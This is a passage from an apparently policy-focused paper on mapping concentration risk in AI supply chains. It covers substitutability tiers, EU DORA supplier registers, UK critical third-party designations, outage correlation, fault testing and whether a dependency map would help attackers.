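- decide how inaccurate a system can become before it counts as having failed
- test the fallbacks
- add up its reliance on each provider

The ranking uses criticality and substitutability. Criticality is how much damage losing the system would do to an important service. Substitutability has three levels: the firm could switch to another model or provider, it could fall back on a reduced or manual process, or it has no workable alternative. Tier 1 contains critical systems with no alternative, and Tier 2 contains critical systems that have one. Systems of low criticality go into Tier 3 if they have no alternative and Tier 4 if the firm could easily replace them.

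One of Shelby's examples is a bank that replaces its fixed rules for monitoring payments with a learned model. If the bank has scrapped the old rules and has no other method, the model is in Tier 1. Maintaining the old rules as a backup would move it to Tier 2. In another example, a customer-service assistant is in Tier 2 as long as the firm's call centre could take over. If the firm cuts the call centre's staff to save money, the assistant moves towards Tier 1, even though the AI hasn't changed. Shelby therefore counts a fallback only if it has staff who practise the work and can still do it.

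This is a sensible way to decide where to spend money first. Its main weakness is that each firm judges substitutability on its own. Ten banks might all name the same second provider, which might not have the capacity to serve them all if they switched at once. Shelby acknowledges that no firm can see this overlap and leaves it as an open problem. The paper's examples are also stylised, so they do not show whether the method finds more hidden dependencies than firms' existing checks do.

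### Where the data could come from

No single source fills in the whole map.

| Source | What it reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| EU supplier registers | Financial firms' suppliers, and some of their subcontractors | Other industries; settings and fallbacks |
| UK critical third parties regime | How well a few large suppliers would cope with disruption | Suppliers that the Treasury has not named |
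| AI bills of materials | The models, data and software inside a product | Where the product runs, and how it fails |
| Internet measurement | Hosting companies and delivery networks visible from outside | Anything behind the first server |
| Outages that coincide | Shared causes that nobody had recorded | Causes that have not yet struck |
| Fault tests | What a controller does, and how long it lasts | Links between suppliers that stay up during the test |

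The EU registers come closest to the table for the invented town. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to keep a register of their contracts for computing services. In one of the register's templates, reproduced by Springlex (2024), firms must link and rank the providers that belong to the same supply chain.

Supervisors have already used the registers to find shared suppliers. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that the selection of critical providers began with data from firms' registers. The resulting list has 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (2026).

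The registers are weakest on the suppliers' suppliers, the column that would change the answer in the invented town. Firms have to report subcontractors only for services that support critical or important functions, according to the European Supervisory Authorities' *Final report on draft ITS on Register of Information* (2024). This spares small firms a lot of paperwork, but one unreported supplier may support hundreds of contracts that each look unimportant. Suppliers also do not always make the information easy to get. Google Cloud's *DORA* guide helps customers fill in two of the templates, but for the one on the supply chain they have to ask their account representative.

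### Britain's critical third parties

Britain started with the largest suppliers. The Treasury can designate a company as a critical third party if the company's failure could threaten the financial system. The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Wraight (2026) reports in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* that the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 on 17 November.

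None of the nine is a stand-alone AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic, although Google and Microsoft also sell AI models. According to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*, a parliamentary committee called in January for the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026. The Treasury has done more to meet that request for cloud providers than for AI providers.

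Regulators can require a designated company to run scenario tests, report incidents and assess itself, according to Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*. These measures could reveal a lot about a supplier's weak points. But the oversight covers only systemic services to the financial sector, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. Robotaxi companies that use a cloud region would therefore benefit only indirectly.

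From 2027, British financial firms will have to give regulators more detail about the third parties they rely on, according to Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system* (2026). The quality of those reports will depend on how well firms know their suppliers' systems. In a 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 24% of respondents reported deep knowledge of the AI systems they get from other companies, compared with 77% for systems they had built themselves. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) also reports that 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts. A firm that relies on assurances can name its direct supplier, but probably not a login service two steps further back in the supply chain.

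### Evidence from outside the contract

An AI bill of materials is a list of what a product contains. It would show if two water companies had built their pump controllers on the same downloaded model, even if they had no supplier in common. It is less useful for a hosted model, because the provider would have to publish the list and might change the model a week later.

Basic internet measurement requires only a computer and public records. The records show which company directs visitors to a website, which network the site's address belongs to and who issued its security certificate. A researcher can look up 10,000 sites and count how many depend on the same delivery network without asking permission. But the records don't show whether a site's server passes customers' questions to a hosted model, and a pump controller on a private network would not appear in them.

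Outage logs can reveal a link that nobody wrote down. If two services are each down 1% of the time and fail independently, they should be down together for about 53 minutes a year. If the logs show ten hours, the services probably share a dependency, or both tend to fail in the same busy periods. With 100 services there are 4,950 pairs to compare, so some will overlap a lot by chance. The logs also don't identify the shared cause, and outsiders could not settle whether the September 2026 outages had one. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) report that members of an advisory group to the two British regulators suggested more standardized reporting of AI incidents. Outages would be much easier to compare if reports recorded start times in the same way and used the same categories.

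### Fault tests as measurement

Blocking a service is the most direct way to learn whether a controller needs it. Software engineers call this chaos testing, and Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers of AI agents carry it out or require it where it applies. An engineer chooses one service, predicts what the controller will do without it, and decides what would end the test. The engineer then blocks the service, first in a copy of the system and later for a small part of the real one, and records when the controller stops and whether its fallback works.

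If the engineer had blocked the login service in the invented town, they would have seen within an hour that three controllers needed it. This test would not have required reading any contracts, but the engineer would have needed to know that the login service existed.

A test can also measure thresholds. The engineer slows the network in small steps instead of cutting it. If the robotaxis stop when replies take 400 milliseconds and the warehouse robots stop at 450, a slowdown to 500 will stop both. A learned controller may have no written trip setting, in which case this test is probably the only way to find its threshold.

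Passing a few tests is weak evidence that a fallback works, since one that fails one time in ten would still pass 30 tests in a row about 4% of the time. The time of each test also matters, as with Italy's emergency plan in 2003.

A customer testing for shared dependencies can block only its own connection to a supplier. If the purchasing agent's owner blocks the main model, the agent switches to its backup and passes the test, because the login service behind both models is still running. Only the suppliers, or a regulator with power over them, could test what happens when that service fails.

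Small tests also miss problems that appear only when many controllers are affected. Cutting off ten robotaxis would not have produced the backlog that stopped Waymo's cars in San Francisco, because the remote staff could have helped all ten. The company would need to simulate the whole fleet, using the request rates it measured in the small test.

Members of the British advisory group similarly observed that testing how failures spread in finance could require several firms to take part. They preferred wargames, which are simulated exercises, to forecasts of specific outcomes. A wargame is safer than a live test, but the players may assume that a fallback works when it doesn't. Using results from each firm's own fault tests in the exercise would reduce that problem.

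### Dependencies that no contract records

Similar protection settings were enough to make the data centres in Virginia disconnect from the grid together, even without a common supplier, so a list of suppliers would not have predicted the event. Matching settings and copied designs are logical dependencies in the four-part scheme from the background section, and they rarely appear in a register of contracts. Advisera's *Commission Implementing Regulation that supports DORA regulation* reproduces the EU's definition of a supply chain as a sequence of contractual arrangements. Two firms that download the same free model, or copy the same retry rule from a manual, may have no contract that records the shared dependency.

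Each shared feature can be added to the map as another column. Useful features to record include the model and its version, the reference design, the trip threshold, the retry interval and the date of the last update. Grid planners have begun to ask data centres for similar details about their electrical protection.

In the invented town, the water pumps and the office cooling might run the same downloaded model. A new column for that model would have an X in both rows. If both owners install a faulty version in the same week, the pumps stop even if the mobile network is working. Stopping all five controllers still takes two events, but a login service failure can now combine with either a mobile network failure or the faulty model. If the two combinations are equally likely, the risk of all five stopping roughly doubles.

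Shared features are harder to find than shared suppliers because they show up only when someone compares firms. The British advisory group noted that correlated errors, too, may spread slowly and become apparent only through such a comparison. There is also no natural limit to the number of columns. Two controllers may share a programming language, chip and training method, and most such similarities are harmless. Investigators' reports on past failures are a good guide to which similarities should have a column. Based on the grid events, thresholds and timers seem a good place to start.

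### Secrecy, change and unrecorded use

Companies have commercial reasons to keep their suppliers and weak points private. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) argues that no single participant in an AI supply chain has a complete picture of it. The developer knows the model's limitations but not how customers will use it, and customers may not know those limitations, often because the information is confidential. Some risks come from the combination of several companies' products, so no company could disclose them even if it wanted to.

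A regulator can order a supplier to disclose its dependencies, and a large customer can demand this in a contract. A small customer usually can't, but it could ask a narrower question whose answer would reveal fewer secrets, such as whether the supplier would keep running if a named cloud region failed.

Maps also go out of date. If each entry has a 5% chance of changing in any month, about 46% of entries will have changed after a year, so about 23 entries in a 50-entry map would be wrong or suspect. An annual survey is therefore a poor basis for a map of AI systems. Software could update part of the map from records of which outside services a controller contacts. It would detect a new model provider within a day, but not a change that the provider made within its own systems.

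Unrecorded use is a more basic obstacle, because a firm can't map controllers it doesn't know about. Shelby describes AI that comes inside a purchased product, or that a team adds without telling the people who keep the register. Payment records and network logs will reveal many of these cases, but they are less likely to reveal AI inside a purchased product, because the vendor pays for the model and connects to it. A firm could require vendors to declare such AI when their contracts are renewed.

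### Would a map help attackers?

A complete map would show an attacker which services to disable. In the invented town, someone who attacked two of the six services at random would have a one in 15 chance of choosing the pair that stops everything, but an attacker with the map would know which pair to choose.

Capable attackers can already work out some of what a map would show, since anyone can measure which delivery networks websites use. But the most valuable entries are likely to be the ones that outsiders can't easily discover. The login service's role, for example, was hard to find even for the town's own mapper, who had the suppliers' cooperation.

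A better reply is that the map lets the owners remove the weakness. Once the cloud region uses a different login service, there is no pair left for an attacker to find. But if the owners leave the weakness in place and the map leaks, they will be worse off than if they had never drawn it.

A map can also be used without many people seeing it. A regulator could hold the full version and tell each company only what it needs to know, for example that its two model providers share a supplier. The regulator could also publish totals, such as the share of a city's emergency services that depend on any one company, without naming the company. The regulator's copy would be an attractive target for theft. Splitting it by industry would limit what a single theft could reveal, but would also hide links between industries, which are some of the most important.

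Companies could go further and withhold their suppliers' names from the regulator. Each would turn the names into codes using a secret key that all the companies hold, and send only the codes. The regulator, which would not have the key, could count how often each code appears and warn the companies that sent the most common ones. If the encoding didn't use a secret key, anyone could encode a list of likely suppliers and look for matches. The scheme therefore fails if one company leaks the key. Different names for the same supplier, such as "AWS" and "Amazon Web Services EMEA SARL", would produce different codes, so the companies would do better to encode official registration numbers.

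The objection is therefore a good reason to keep a detailed map private, but a weak reason not to make one. The public has little need for the details that help attackers most, such as names, locations and exact settings. For a resident of the invented town, it would be enough to know that one company's failure could stop four of the town's five controllers, and whether anyone is working to fix that dependence. The resident wouldn't need to know which login service the cloud region uses.
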